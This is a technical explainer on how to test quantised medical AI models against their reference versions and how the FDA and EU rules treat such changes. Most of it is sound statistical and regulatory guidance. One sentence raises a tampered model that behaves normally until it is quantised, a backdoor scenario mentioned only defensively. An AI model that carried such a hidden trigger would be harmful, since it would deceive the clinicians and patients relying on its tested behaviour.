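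Drug researchers use a non-inferiority trial to compare a new treatment with an established one, and a developer can compare a quantised model with its reference model in the same way. Before the trial, the researchers choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of efficacy they would accept. Afterwards they calculate a 95% confidence interval for the loss, and the new treatment passes only if the whole interval lies below the margin. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) sets out this procedure for medicines.

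Suppose the margin is a loss of 1 percentage point in sensitivity. Three tests of different sizes could give these results:

| Patients with the disease | Measured loss, in points | 95% interval | p-value for a difference | Loss of 1 point ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.4 | −0.8 to 1.6 | 0.75 | No |
| 2,100 | 0.3 | −0.3 to 0.9 | 0.44 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.0005 | Yes |

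Neither the test with 500 patients nor the one with 2,100 shows a significant difference, but only the 2,100-patient test rules out a loss of 1 point. In the test with 10,000 patients, the quantised model is clearly worse but still passes because its loss is small. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US drug regulator, has worked cases with the same combinations.

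*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) reports that an INT8 version of Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.61 points lower than the original on 20,282 questions, with a standard error of 0.14. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.9 points, so the loss is real but smaller than 1 point.

A careless test makes a quantised model more likely to pass. The EMA draft warns that a trial that detects differences poorly makes two treatments look more alike than they are. A test set full of obvious tumours would have the same effect, because the original and quantised models would both find them all. One safeguard is to run the same test on a deliberately damaged model, such as a 3-bit version. If that model also passes, the test is too easy.

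A quantised model and the original can agree with each other and both be wrong, so the developer should compare the outputs of both with confirmed diagnoses as well as with each other.

### Choosing the margin

Clinicians who treat the disease and a statistician should set the margin together before anyone sees the results, because an engineer who picks it afterwards can always find one that the model passes. EMA's 2005 guideline, which the draft will replace, requires both clinical and statistical grounds for the margin and offers no single rule for all situations. The health economics consultancy YHEC (2021) applies the same idea to health technologies in general and bases the margin on how much loss of effectiveness would be clinically important.

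Expressing a margin as a number of patients makes it easier to judge. If a programme screens 100,000 people a year and 1% of them have the disease, a one-percentage-point loss of sensitivity means ten more missed cases a year. Missing ten slow-growing tumours that the next screening would probably catch is less serious than missing ten strokes. The loss also matters less if a radiologist reads every scan anyway than if the software decides which scans a radiologist sees first.

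The reference model's benefit sets an upper limit on the margin. According to the FDA guidance on drug trials, the margin can't exceed the whole effect of the established drug, and researchers usually choose a smaller one by clinical judgement. Suppose radiologists find 85% of cases on their own and 88% with the reference model. A margin of 3 points would let a quantised model pass even if radiologists found no more cases with it than on their own.

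Specificity needs a separate margin. In the same screening programme, a one-point loss of specificity would cause 990 more false alarms a year.

A wider margin may be reasonable if the clinic could not run the reference model. For example, a village clinic with only a handheld scanner has to choose between the quantised model and no model, so it is more useful to compare the quantised model with the care patients get now.

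Losses within the margin can also add up. If a developer releases five successive versions and compares each only with the one before, every version could lose just under 1 point and pass, and the fifth could be almost 5 points worse than the model that clinicians validated. Comparing every version with the original model prevents this.

### Comparing both models on the same patients

The most efficient design runs both models on the same patients. Here is how the 2,100 patients with the disease in the earlier table might divide:

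| | Quantised model detects | Quantised model misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model detects | 1,866 | 24 | 1,890 |
| Reference model misses | 18 | 192 | 210 |
| Total | 1,884 | 216 | 2,100 |

Sensitivity falls from 90.0% to 89.7% after quantisation. The two models disagree about 42 patients (2%), whom statisticians call discordant cases. The quantised model misses 24 patients that the original detected (b) and detects 18 that the original missed (c).

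McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the discordant cases. If quantisation does as much good as harm, each of them is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like the toss of a coin. The original version of the test calculates

(b − c)² / (b + c) = 36 / 42 = 0.86

and calls the difference significant at the 5% level if the result is above 3.84. An exact version asks how often 42 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 24 to 18. The answer is 44% of the time, so this difference could easily be chance.

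McNemar's test can detect a loss but can't rule one out. That takes a confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity. With n patients who have the disease:

loss = (b − c) / n = 6 / 2,100 = 0.29 points

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = 0.31 points

The 95% interval is the loss plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives −0.32 to 0.89 points. This is below the 1-point margin, so the quantised model passes. The formula is unreliable with fewer than about ten discordant cases, and a statistician would then use an exact method instead.

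Results must be counted by patient. Three scans of one patient tend to give the same result, so treating them as three patients makes the confidence interval too narrow.

### How many patients the test needs

The formula for the number of patients follows from the standard error. Let ψ be the share of discordant cases among patients with the disease, and δ the margin. If the two models are truly equally sensitive, the standard error is √(ψ/n). The interval extends 1.96 standard errors above the measured loss, and in nine tests out of ten chance will push the measured loss no more than 1.28 standard errors above its true value. For a 90% chance of passing, the margin therefore has to be at least 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 standard errors, which gives:

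n ≈ (1.96 + 1.28)² ψ / δ²

| Discordant cases | Patients needed, margin of 1 point | Patients needed, margin of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,100 | 525 |
| 5% | 5,250 | 1,310 |
| 10% | 10,500 | 2,620 |

These are all patients with the disease. Halving the margin quadruples the number, while a model with fewer flips needs fewer patients.

Testing the original and quantised models on different patients would require far more patients than testing both on the same ones. With a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 1 percentage point, each model would need about 18,900 patients with the disease.

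The formula assumes that quantisation causes no true loss. If the true loss is half a point, only half a point of the margin is left, and the test needs about 8,400 patients instead of 2,100. A developer also has to estimate ψ before the test, for example from a pilot with 200 patients who have the disease. Flips in the general population are a poor substitute, because most people tested are healthy and many of them score far below the threshold.

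### When the finding is rare

Even 525 patients can be hard to find for a rare disease. A simpler calculation helps if the quantised model loses no detections in the test. Suppose the model loses the detection in a share p of patients with the finding. The chance of seeing no loss among 300 such patients is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 1%. So if a test of 300 patients with the finding shows no lost detections, the developer can be 95% confident that the true loss is below about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three because the limit is about 3/n for n patients.

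A single lost detection among the 300 patients would raise the upper limit on the loss rate from 1% to 1.6%. A model that truly loses 0.5% of detections would have only a 22% chance of losing none in 300 patients. The interval in a non-inferiority trial is slightly stricter, with only a 2.5% chance of error at its upper end, so keeping the limit at 1% would take about 370 patients with no lost detections.

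If one person in 1,000 has the finding, it takes 300,000 unselected scans to include 300 patients with it. A hospital that performs 30,000 a year would need ten years to collect them.

An enriched test set shortens the time needed to collect enough patients with the disease. Sensitivity is measured only on these patients, so the developer can gather 300 of them from the archives of many hospitals and add a smaller number of healthy people to measure false alarms. But an archive search finds only patients who were diagnosed, so it may miss the faintest cases, which have small score gaps and are the most likely to flip after quantisation. The developer must also select cases without regard to either model's output. If the test set contained only cases that the reference model had flagged, the test could show detections lost to quantisation but not detections gained.

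Clinicians can also review flips in ordinary scans. The developer runs both models on all 300,000 scans, without needing diagnoses in advance, and sends clinicians only those on which the models disagree. If the models disagree on 1%, clinicians review 3,000 scans, which must include every lost detection. Kübler and colleagues show that dropping the cases on which two models agree doesn't change a test's power to detect a difference between them.

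The reviewers should not know which model gave which answer. A later biopsy or follow-up scan is better evidence than a second look at the same image. The review gives the number of detections lost and gained per 100,000 scans, which may be more useful to a clinic than a percentage. It doesn't reveal patients whom both models missed, so it measures only the change in sensitivity.

Synthetic stress cases are even easier to produce. A developer can add metal streaks, noise or patient movement to ordinary scans and check whether the quantised model's output changes more than the reference model's. This is a good way to find faults such as clipping, but it doesn't measure how often they will occur, and simulated streaks may differ from real ones in ways that affect the network's output.

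For a serious rare finding, the best plan is probably to look for faults with synthetic cases first, then get the main result from a test set enriched with that finding, and review cases where quantisation changed the model's output to catch what the archive lacks. If the confidence interval is still too wide, the developer can leave that finding to the reference model or a radiologist.

### The exact file on the exact device

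The clinical comparison is the most expensive part of the work, so the cheaper technical checks should come first. A fault found afterwards could mean repeating the whole comparison.

The developer should begin by testing the file that the clinic will run, because a quantised model may go through several conversions between the research program and the device, and each can change its answers. In the plant-disease study, Ahmed and Abbas ran the finished file on all 16,363 test images and found that six answers differed from those of the INT8 model they had made it from. Two went from right to wrong, three from wrong to right and one from one wrong answer to another, and all six were close calls. They also published a digital fingerprint of the file, which lets anyone check that a copy is identical. But they ran the file on a server, not on a phone, so its behaviour on the intended device is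 still unknown.

A quantised model can score much lower in one program than in another. When Kübler and colleagues ran a 4-bit version of Llama-3.3-70B in vLLM, a program for serving language models, its average score was 17.7%, against 57.2% for the original. The same file lost much less in a different program, and they suspect a bug in vLLM. A hospital that tested the model only in the other program would have missed the large drop in vLLM.

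Even correct software can change a model's answers on the same hardware. In *The Integer Alibi*, Chen (2026) changed only the code that multiplies INT8 matrices, keeping the same model, graphics card and other software. None of the 64 generated texts stayed the same. With the preceding text held fixed, 4.7% of 16,384 word choices changed. The figure was 34% in the tenth of cases with the smallest gaps between candidate words' scores, and no choices changed where the gap was large.

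Chen traced the difference between the two versions of the code to the step after the integer sums, in which the software multiplies each sum by the scales and rounds the result. Both versions compute the sums themselves exactly. When Chen changed the weight scales to powers of two, which makes the multiplication exact too, the two versions produced identical texts. The study covers one graphics card and one family of models, and it doesn't show that either version's texts were worse. Chen chose the version deliberately, but serving programs normally select it automatically when they load a model, and few users would notice which version is running.

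Chen points out that on some older processors, one widely used library adds pairs of 8-bit products in a 16-bit register and clips any sum beyond the register's limit. With activations up to 255 and weights up to 127, two products can add up to 64,770, but the register can hold at most 32,767. A graphics card would calculate the same sum correctly.

The developer should record the model file's fingerprint, the runtime and driver versions, the hardware and the batch size, and repeat the technical checks whenever one of them changes. Running the reference model twice is also useful, because it shows how many answers change without quantisation. In tests by Kübler and colleagues, 1.3% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers switched between right and wrong on a plain rerun. The figure was 2.4% with one graphics card instead of eight, and 2.7% to 2.8% with a different program or type of card.

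A tampered model can behave normally until someone quantises it, so the developer should check where the model came from and repeat the safety tests after quantisation.

### Looking inside the network

Once the file runs correctly, the developer can check for clipping by counting how many activations fall outside the calibrated range in each layer for each patient. If calibration covered 99.99% of values, about 1 in 10,000 should fall outside the range. A scan with 1 in 100 outside it in some layer is a warning, even if the final answer looks reasonable. Activations should be counted before the clamp, because afterwards a clipped value looks the same as one that just reached the limit. If the device doesn't allow this, the developer can estimate the count by simulating the network.

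The developer can use these counts to decide which patients to add to the test set. If all the scans with high counts come from people with implants, or from one scanner, the developer has found a group missing from the calibration set.

Comparing the quantised and reference models layer by layer helps to find why a score changed. The developer runs the same scan through both and notes where their activations begin to diverge. Boggust and colleagues report that practitioners often do this, but that a layer's output can change either because the layer itself lost precision or because its input had already changed in an earlier layer. Giving each layer the reference model's activations as input separates the two causes. Chen used a similar method, giving both versions of the code identical inputs at each of 196 layers, and found differences in 188, none larger than one rounding step.

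A large error in one layer is worth investigating, but it does not prove harm. The final scores matter more, so the developer should also plot the quantised model's scores against the reference model's to look for a shift.

### The threshold and the breakdown

If the scores have shifted, the developer needs a new operating threshold. It must be chosen using patients outside the test set, because a threshold fitted to chance features of the test set would make the model look better than it is. If those patients have diagnoses, the developer can choose the threshold that restores the reference model's sensitivity. If they don't, and the reference model flags 7% of their scans, the developer can find the threshold at which the quantised model also flags 7%. This corrects a shift that is the same for everyone, but not one that affects only some patients.

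The developer then freezes the file and threshold and runs the main comparison, reporting results separately for each finding, patient group, scanner and hospital. The test should include at least one hospital that supplied no scans for range calibration. Otherwise it can't show how well the fixed ranges work on scans from unfamiliar equipment.

In the plant-disease study, the small quantised network and the large reference network disagreed on 240 images. The reference alone was right on 105 and the small network alone on 97, which gives p = 0.62 in McNemar's test. But in the fruit classes, the average share of images recognised was 7.0 percentage points lower with the small network. Its smaller size probably contributed more to this drop than quantisation did. Ahmed and Abbas chose the fruit classes after seeing the errors, so part of the drop may be chance.

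With many groups, some will look worse by chance. If a developer tests 20 groups at the 5% level and quantisation affects none of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. Kübler and colleagues account for this by finding the group with the strongest evidence of a loss, then simulating how often chance alone would produce evidence that strong in any group.

Most small groups also can't rule out a substantial loss of detections. With 60 patients and no lost detections, the true loss could still be as high as 5%. Reporting the number of patients, the lost and gained detections and the interval for each group is more honest than marking each one "passed".

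### Extra tests for language models

Exam questions cover only part of what a clinical language model does. The test should also include the kinds of open-ended tasks the hospital plans to give the model, such as summarising notes or answering patients' questions. Clinicians who don't know which model wrote each answer can then check it for missing findings, invented facts and wrong doses.

Marking thousands of answers by hand is slow, so developers often use another language model as the grader. The same fixed grader should mark answers from both the original and quantised models, and it should be separate from both. Clinicians should also mark a sample to check that the grader detects the errors that matter.

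Grades on a scale don't fit into McNemar's table, so Kübler and colleagues recommend a permutation test for them. For each question, the software takes the difference between the two models' grades. It then swaps the models' labels on a random selection of questions and recalculates the average difference. It repeats this thousands of times and counts how often the result is at least as large as the real average difference.

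The table also works for refusals. One cell counts the harmful requests that the reference model refused and the quantised model answered, and another counts the reverse. A second table should cover reasonable medical questions, because a model that refuses more of those is also worse. Both tables need many requests. If 10% of refusals change, a test with 450 requests can be expected to rule out only losses of about 5 percentage points or more. The requests should be in the languages that the hospital's patients and staff use.

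Kübler and colleagues also tried to shorten such tests. They ran the original model ten times with some randomness and dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong, almost half of a set of 12,032. The remaining questions still contained 86% of the flips that a 4-bit version caused. This is a sensible way to screen many versions quickly, but it is less suitable for the final safety test, because the other 14% of flips were on questions the original had answered consistently, where a clinician would have had most reason to trust it.

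### What formal verification can add

All of these tests use samples of patients. Formal verification instead tries to prove a statement about every input within some region, for example that no small change to a scan can make the two models' scores differ by more than 0.05.

Verifying a network is difficult because there are so many cases to consider. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) proves that checking a quantised network against simple linear conditions is NP-complete, as it is for an ordinary network. No known method solves all NP-complete problems quickly, and using fewer bits doesn't make verification easier. The paper also warns that many tools assume exact arithmetic, so their guarantees may not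 hold on a real device, which rounds its results.

Some methods avoid the search by calculating limits that the quantisation error cannot exceed, though the true error may be well below them. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* tested this on ten aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons, at 6, 8 and 10 bits. The calculations took less than a second. The tightest method confined the error to an interval 1.4 wide on average when each input could vary by 0.012, but the interval was 435 wide, too wide to be useful, when each input could vary by 0.10.

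Tools that check the program code itself, including its floating-point rounding, have had even less success. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), they solved less than 10% of the problems that involved whole networks.

A weaker guarantee is possible for larger networks. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) certifies that the original and compressed networks nearly agree on at least a chosen share, such as 99.99%, of the inputs around a given one. Their largest network had five layers of 2,048 neurons and took colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, but they had pruned it rather than quantised it. The percentage is a share of random points around one image, not of patients, and the remaining 0.01% could include a realistic scan.

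A CT slice of 512 × 512 pixels has 262,144 inputs, compared with 3,072 for those small colour images and five for the aircraft networks. Formal methods may soon be practical for a network like the heartbeat classifier, which has 20,861 weights, since the aircraft networks have about 13,000. For scans and language models, published methods work only at far smaller sizes than required, so clinical evidence has to come from testing.

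### Running both models side by side

Before switching, the clinic can run the quantised model alongside the reference model on scans from current patients. Staff see only the reference model's answers, while the software stores both models' answers. These scans include damaged files, unusual patient positions and new scanner settings that a test set may lack.

Clinicians review the disagreements as they arise. At 200 scans a day and a flip rate of 1%, they review two a day. The comparison should continue until it includes enough patients with the disease. If 1% of scans show the disease, collecting 525 cases takes about nine months. A wearable monitor can't run both models, but it can store a sample of recordings for a server to run through the reference model later.

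Monitoring has to continue after the switch to the quantised model. The simplest measure is the share of scans that the model flags. If it normally flags 7% of 1,000 scans a week, the weekly figure will rarely fall below 4.6% or rise above 9.4% by chance, so a result outside those limits needs an explanation. The software can also track clipped activations, the spread of scores and how often the model abstains.

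None of these measures would reveal the loss of a rare finding. If one patient in 1,000 has it and the model begins to miss a third of those cases, the share of flagged scans falls by only about 0.03 percentage points. The clinic therefore also needs to send a random sample of scans to the reference model and compare the software's answers with later diagnoses.

The rules for returning to the reference model should be written down before the switch, while nobody has a reason to defend the new version. They should name the person who can order the return and the events that require it, such as the share of flagged cases staying outside its limits for two weeks, or a serious case that the quantised model misses and the reference model detects. A new runtime, driver or scanner should trigger the technical checks again, in addition to anything regulators require for a change to a device.

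A clinic can switch back to the reference model only if that model is still installed and working, so staff should practise the switch. A clinic whose hardware can't run the reference model needs another fallback, such as having a radiologist read every scan until the developer fixes the fault.

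## How device regulators treat a quantised version of a model

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) general rules for software changes also apply to AI models. Neither *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (FDA, 2017) nor the main text of *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024) mentions quantisation or model compression. The 2017 document uses the word "precision" only for the repeatability of laboratory tests. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) and AI Act also set general tests for changes and have no specific rule for number formats. The conclusions below about how these rules apply to quantisation are therefore inferences, and a regulator could disagree with any of them.

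How regulators treat a quantised model depends largely on who quantises it and when. A manufacturer can do so before the product is first authorised or after it is on sale, and a hospital can quantise an open model for its own use.

### Quantising before the first authorisation

In the first and simplest case, the quantised model is the product, so there is no change to assess, and the manufacturer's evidence should come from the file it will sell. For example, test results for the FP32 reference model would not have shown the loss in the INT8 fracture classifier.

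In the US, a device usually reaches the market by one of three routes. In a 510(k) submission, the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk, and premarket approval (PMA) is for the highest-risk devices.

FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) sets out what a submission for an AI device should contain. It has sections on risk assessment, data management, model description and development, validation, labelling, cybersecurity and monitoring after release. FDA also wants evidence on whether the device benefits all relevant demographic groups similarly. A quantised model's number format would fit most naturally in the model description, and tests of the quantised file in the validation section.

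The document is still a draft. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that FDA made finalising it a top priority for the 12 months from October 2026. Even the final version will contain recommendations, not binding rules.

Regulation of medical language models is less settled. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, asking for comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). Taylor's list of priorities also includes draft guidance on generative AI.

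Manufacturers in both the US and Europe commonly follow ISO 14971, an international standard for risk management that defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. For a quantised model, the hazards would include a missed bleed caused by clipped activations, and one control might be to have a radiologist read every scan.

IEC 62304 covers the software life cycle, including version control, third-party components and the safety effects of changes. A manufacturer following it would track the conversion software and runtime as components, and keep records that link the calibration set and settings to the final file. The systematic review of imaging studies found little about this kind of traceability.

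### When a change needs a new 510(k)

A manufacturer that quantises a model already on sale has to decide whether FDA must review it again. US rules require a new 510(k) for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", for better or worse, or for a major change in its intended use. If the change needs a new 510(k), the manufacturer can't sell the changed device until FDA clears it.

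The manufacturer makes the first decision. FDA provides a flowchart, which might work like this for quantisation:

1. Is the change only for cybersecurity? No.
2. Does it only return the device to its cleared specification? No.
3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device doesn't already control, or require a new or changed safety measure? Possibly. Clipping could be a new cause of missed diagnoses, and a new operating threshold might count as a changed safety measure.
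4. Could it significantly affect clinical functionality, or performance specifications tied to the intended use? Possibly. These specifications can include speed and response time.

If the answer at step 3 or 4 is yes, the manufacturer probably needs a new 510(k). If every answer is no, the manufacturer should consider three further types of change before it files a record of its reasoning internally. "Infrastructure" changes include new compilers and software libraries, "architecture" changes include support for new hardware, and "core algorithm" changes affect the calculations behind the device's intended use. Quantisation can involve all three, because the model may get a new runtime and a new chip as well as new weights.

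The manufacturer must submit a new 510(k) if the risk assessment shows that a change could have a significant effect, even if all routine tests succeed. If the assessment shows no such effect but a test gives an unexpected result, the manufacturer must go through the flowchart again.

FDA also notes that traditional statistics can't give the probability of a software failure, so a manufacturer may have to judge the risk by severity alone. This reasoning suits ordinary programming errors better than quantised networks, because a developer can measure how often quantisation changes a network's answers. For a very rare finding, though, the manufacturer may have too few cases to estimate that probability, and it is then safer to judge the risk by severity.

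The manufacturer must compare each new version with the one that FDA last cleared, not just with the previous release, so several small changes can together require a submission.

### An optimisation or a changed algorithm?

Manufacturers could read these rules in two ways. FDA gives hypothetical examples that help to compare them:

| Change | Effect on results | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory analyser handles 5% more samples because it moves them faster | None | Keep a record |
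| A laboratory analyser handles 20% more samples because it shortens the chemical reaction | Could affect diagnosis | New 510(k) |
| A hospital monitor gets a modified algorithm for detecting dangerous heart rhythms | Changes sensitivity and specificity | New 510(k) |

On the first reading, quantisation is an optimisation, like the change to the analyser that moves samples faster. The network keeps its structure, training and intended use, and only its arithmetic becomes less precise. FDA also says that minor changes to make software easier to maintain, within its existing specification, are unlikely to need a new 510(k).

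On the second reading, quantisation changes the calculation that produces the diagnosis. It saves time by using less exact arithmetic, much as the second analyser does by shortening the reaction. A complete rewrite of a core algorithm may need a new 510(k) even if the performance claims stay the same, because it could affect performance indirectly.

The second reading seems stronger for a diagnostic network with INT8 activations, because published accuracy losses vary so widely that a manufacturer can hardly rule out a significant effect before testing. The first reading is easier to defend for FP16, or for 8-bit weights with floating-point activations, particularly if a pilot finds almost no flips. FDA encourages manufacturers to discuss such "gray areas" with the office that reviewed the device.

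Manufacturers must test the quantised model under either reading, because US quality rules require them to verify, validate and document design changes whether or not they submit them to FDA. In practice, the readings differ in whether FDA sees the evidence before the new version reaches patients. The rule is stricter for PMA devices, where any change that affects safety or effectiveness generally needs FDA's approval.

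A smaller model may also lead to a new use. If a manufacturer moves a model from a hospital workstation to a handheld scanner for paramedics, it has to assess the new users and setting as well as the new number format.

### A change plan for a move to INT8

A manufacturer can ask FDA to approve a future change in advance through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that this allows updates without a new marketing application for each change in the plan. The final guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from 18 August 2025, according to Yoo (2025), in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*. It recommends the same three parts as the December 2024 version:

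- a description of the planned modifications
- a modification protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will make, test and release them
- an impact assessment, which weighs their benefits and risks.

The 2024 version divides the protocol into four components. The table applies them to imaginary software that detects bleeding on head CT scans.

| Part of the plan | What it might contain for INT8 |
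|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Conversion of the weights and activations from FP32 to INT8 with static ranges, for a named workstation and runtime. Same intended use, one update for all hospitals, installed manually. |
| Protocol: data management | Calibration scans from several scanners, including patients with metal implants. Separate scans for choosing the threshold. Test scans from other hospitals, kept away from the developers. |
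| Protocol: re-training practices | No retraining. Conversion software and settings, layers left in floating point, and the rule for setting a new threshold. |
| Protocol: performance evaluation | Tests of the finished file on the workstation against the original device and the latest version. Non-inferiority margins for sensitivity and specificity, with results by type of bleed, patient group and scanner. |
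| Protocol: update procedures | Installation, new labelling, notices to users, monitoring and conditions for returning to FP32. |
| Impact assessment | Faster results, weighed against clipping, missed small bleeds and uneven losses between groups. How the tests address each risk, and how INT8 interacts with other planned changes. |

A plan to "optimise the model for efficiency" would be too vague, because FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific modifications that the manufacturer can verify and validate. Compatibility with different hardware is the closest match to quantisation among the types of change that FDA considers suitable.

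Whether FDA would accept a small loss of accuracy is less clear. Modifications in a plan should maintain or improve safety or effectiveness. In one of FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains a patient monitor to give fewer false alarms while keeping its sensitivity within a non-inferiority margin of the original. Patients in that example get a clinical benefit in return for any small loss of sensitivity. INT8 may only make a device faster or cheaper, so a manufacturer should discuss the margin with FDA before submitting the plan.

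If the INT8 version fails its test and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the result and not implement the change. A plan for INT8 would not cover INT4. Departing from the plan may make the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and FDA can then seek to seize it or stop its sale.

FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, stresses that plans are optional and cover only changes that would otherwise need a new submission. FDA has to authorise a plan together with a device, so a manufacturer without a plan would need a new submission to add one, and might as well submit the INT8 version directly. A plan is more useful before the first authorisation, or when the manufacturer expects several conversions for different chips.

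FDA recommends that the device's public summary describe the planned modifications, how the manufacturer will test them and how users will hear about them. That list doesn't include the current model's number format, so a hospital that wants to know whether it is buying a quantised model should ask the manufacturer.

### Changes under European law

Most diagnostic software in the EU needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices under the MDR. Manufacturers must tell the notified body about substantial changes to their quality system or the range of devices it covers. For the highest-risk devices, they also need approval for any change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. Much as under the US rules, the question is whether converting a model to INT8 counts as such a change.

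The term "significant change" matters most for older products. Devices certified under the EU's previous rules can stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class, but only if the manufacturer makes no significant change to their design or intended purpose. The EU guidance on this transition, MDCG 2020-3, treats a changed algorithm as significant. If a notified body regarded quantisation as such a change, the manufacturer would need an MDR certificate before selling the INT8 version.

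The MDR's rules on device identifiers offer some support for treating quantisation as either a major or a minor change. Software needs a new device identifier after a change to its original performance, safety, intended use or interpretation of data, and the listed examples include modified algorithms and new operating platforms. Minor revisions, such as those for "operating efficiency", need only a new production identifier. A manufacturer could describe INT8 quantisation as an efficiency measure, but this would be hard to defend if the model's outputs changed noticeably. The identifier rules don't determine whether the notified body must approve a change.

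The AI Act sets a separate test for changes to high-risk AI, which includes AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs assessment by a notified body. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Those requirements include accuracy and robustness, so an unplanned move to INT8 could qualify. A manufacturer that described and tested the INT8 version in the original assessment would have a good argument that the move is not a substantial modification.

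The Act as passed in 2024 applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest. In either case, the duties do not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026, but the MDR already does.

### A hospital that quantises an open model

In the third case, the developer of the open model may never have intended it for medicine. The hospital gives it a medical purpose and so may become the manufacturer of a medical device, depending on the exact task. At University Hospital Bonn, translating a radiology report into another language is probably not a medical purpose under the MDR, but drafting conclusions from the findings comes much closer to being one.

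The MDR has an exemption for devices that health institutions make and use themselves. The hospital doesn't need a notified body, but the device must still meet the general safety and performance requirements. The main conditions are:

- The hospital does not transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.
- It has a suitable quality management system and documents the design, manufacture and performance of the device.
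- It justifies why no equivalent device on the market meets the specific needs of its patients at an appropriate level of performance.
- It publishes a declaration about the device, reviews experience from clinical use and corrects any problems.

The third condition may be the hardest to meet. A hospital that quantises a model because it can't afford a commercial product has a financial reason, which isn't obviously a specific need of its patients. Keeping patient data in-house might be a stronger argument, unless a commercial product also runs on the hospital's own servers.

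A device under this exemption does not go to a notified body, so the AI Act's high-risk rules for medical devices apparently would not apply to it. The Act separately lists emergency triage software as a high-risk use, so a hospital can't rely on that argument for a triage model.

US law has no matching set of conditions for software that hospitals make themselves. Its definition of a device excludes some software that supports clinicians, but not software that analyses medical images. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports a proposal by Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA head, that Congress create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use. Gottlieb opposes both regulating these models as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated. Three experts interviewed by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, supported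 the idea. Even if Congress adopted it, the rules might not cover a small community hospital that downloads and quantises a model.

The United Kingdom differs mainly in this third case. Northern Ireland follows the MDR, but Great Britain's rules are based on older EU law and mostly cover devices that a manufacturer places on the market. A hospital that quantises a model and uses it only on its own patients may therefore fall outside them. NHS organisations in England must still follow DCB0160, a clinical safety standard for health software that requires them to assess a system's risks before using it and when they change it.
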